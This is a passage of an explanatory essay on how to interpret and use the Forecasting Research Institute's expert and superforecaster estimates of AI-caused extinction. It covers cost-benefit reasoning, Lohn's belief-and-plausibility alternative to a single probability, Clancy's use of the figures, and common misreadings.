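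The size of the loss can matter more than the forecast. If someone also counts future generations, and thinks there could be a thousand times as many people as are alive today, the expected benefit at 0.38% rises to about $3,000 trillion. Almost any policy that works would then be worth its cost, whichever group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should make people believe in God. Their objection is a good reason to be careful with enormous values, but the $1 trillion policy is worth its cost without them.

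The share of the risk that a policy removes is also very uncertain. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the benefits fall tenfold, more than the eightfold difference between the two medians. FRI's chief executive says in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026) that forecasts of how much a safeguard would help are often the most useful to decision-makers. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, similarly said at a Harvard Kennedy School (2026) panel that officials should judge their success in disasters by how much harm they avoid.

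A forecast of extinction doesn't provide this information, and it can mislead people about whether to act. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone is sure that a government mission will deflect it, the forecast of extinction is close to zero, but the mission is still necessary. Some skeptics' forecasts are low partly because they expect societies to respond to danger, so those forecasts may be too low if governments use them as a reason to do nothing.

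Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are the easiest to agree on, but the second condition is too strict. It would rule out fire insurance, which most people buy even though it would be a waste of money if their house couldn't burn.

### Whether one probability is the right answer

In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

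Lohn would have experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability depends only on the first two:

Probability = certain it will / (certain it will + certain it won't)

In this made-up example, the answers match the XPT's medians:

| | Certain of extinction | Certain of no extinction | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
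|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 0.1% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 3% | 96.8% |
| Superforecaster | 0.1% | 26.2% | 73.7% | 0.38% | 73.8% |

These two people agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree only about the evidence against it, so they should spend their time discussing the evidence against. Nobody knows whether the XPT's participants were like this, because FRI didn't ask. Lohn suggests asking experts two more questions: how strong the evidence for is, and how strong the evidence against is. Lohn says that Rosenberg and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their study, also called for more attention to alternatives to probability.

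The extra questions are easy to ask and could be informative, but they can't replace the probability. For the $10 trillion policy, the expert's Belief of 0.1% gives a benefit of $0.8 trillion and their Plausibility of 96.8% gives $774 trillion, so a minister who knew only those two figures wouldn't know whether to go ahead.

How to combine opinions is also still a problem. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that these methods can give strange and varied results, and that people have less practice with them than with probabilities.

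Cruxes already let forecasters express much of their ignorance in probabilities. If two forecasters both say 1%, but one would raise that to 30% after an alarming incident and the other would stay at 1%, a decision-maker learns that the first is much less sure.

### How people have used the figures

The most thorough use of the XPT is Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which examines whether faster science is good for the world. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help someone engineer a deadly virus. Clancy compares the benefits with the danger implied by the XPT's forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median domain expert gave 10.25%.

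Leaving aside the risk that civilization ends, Clancy calculates that faster science is worthwhile if the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to the share of people who die each year. The experts' forecast of this increase is about 20 times the superforecasters', but both are well below that level, so the conclusion is the same with either forecast.

The choice of forecast matters once Clancy includes extinction, because the experts' estimate of the annual risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, one version of the model counts against speeding up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current human welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same result. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but shows both results, so readers who disagree can use the other.

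According to FRI's chief executive, the XPT also helped inspire the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The grantmaker could invite these proposals without choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

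The chief executive also lists citations of FRI's research in the *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index* and reports by RAND, a research organization that advises governments. Citations show that people noticed the work, but not that it changed their decisions. FRI says that it has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much difference the work made.

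### Common misreadings

The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause, and their figure for AI was less than half of that. One person who replied to FRI's chief executive mistook the 1% for the AI forecast and called it "ludicrous" because it was so low.

The concerned group's 25% in the 2023 study was a forecast of existential catastrophe, which included a practically permanent collapse as well as extinction. Lohn at one point describes it as a forecast of extinction, but the group's median forecasts for extinction alone added up to only about 15%.

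**Misunderstanding what FRI paid for.** Narayanan and Kapoor worry that participants had an incentive to predict each other's forecasts, which could lead to groupthink. This concern doesn't apply to the 3% and 0.38% figures, which come from the separate, unpaid forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that future participants may anchor on the published medians, so an organizer who repeats the XPT should collect first forecasts before showing anyone the old results.
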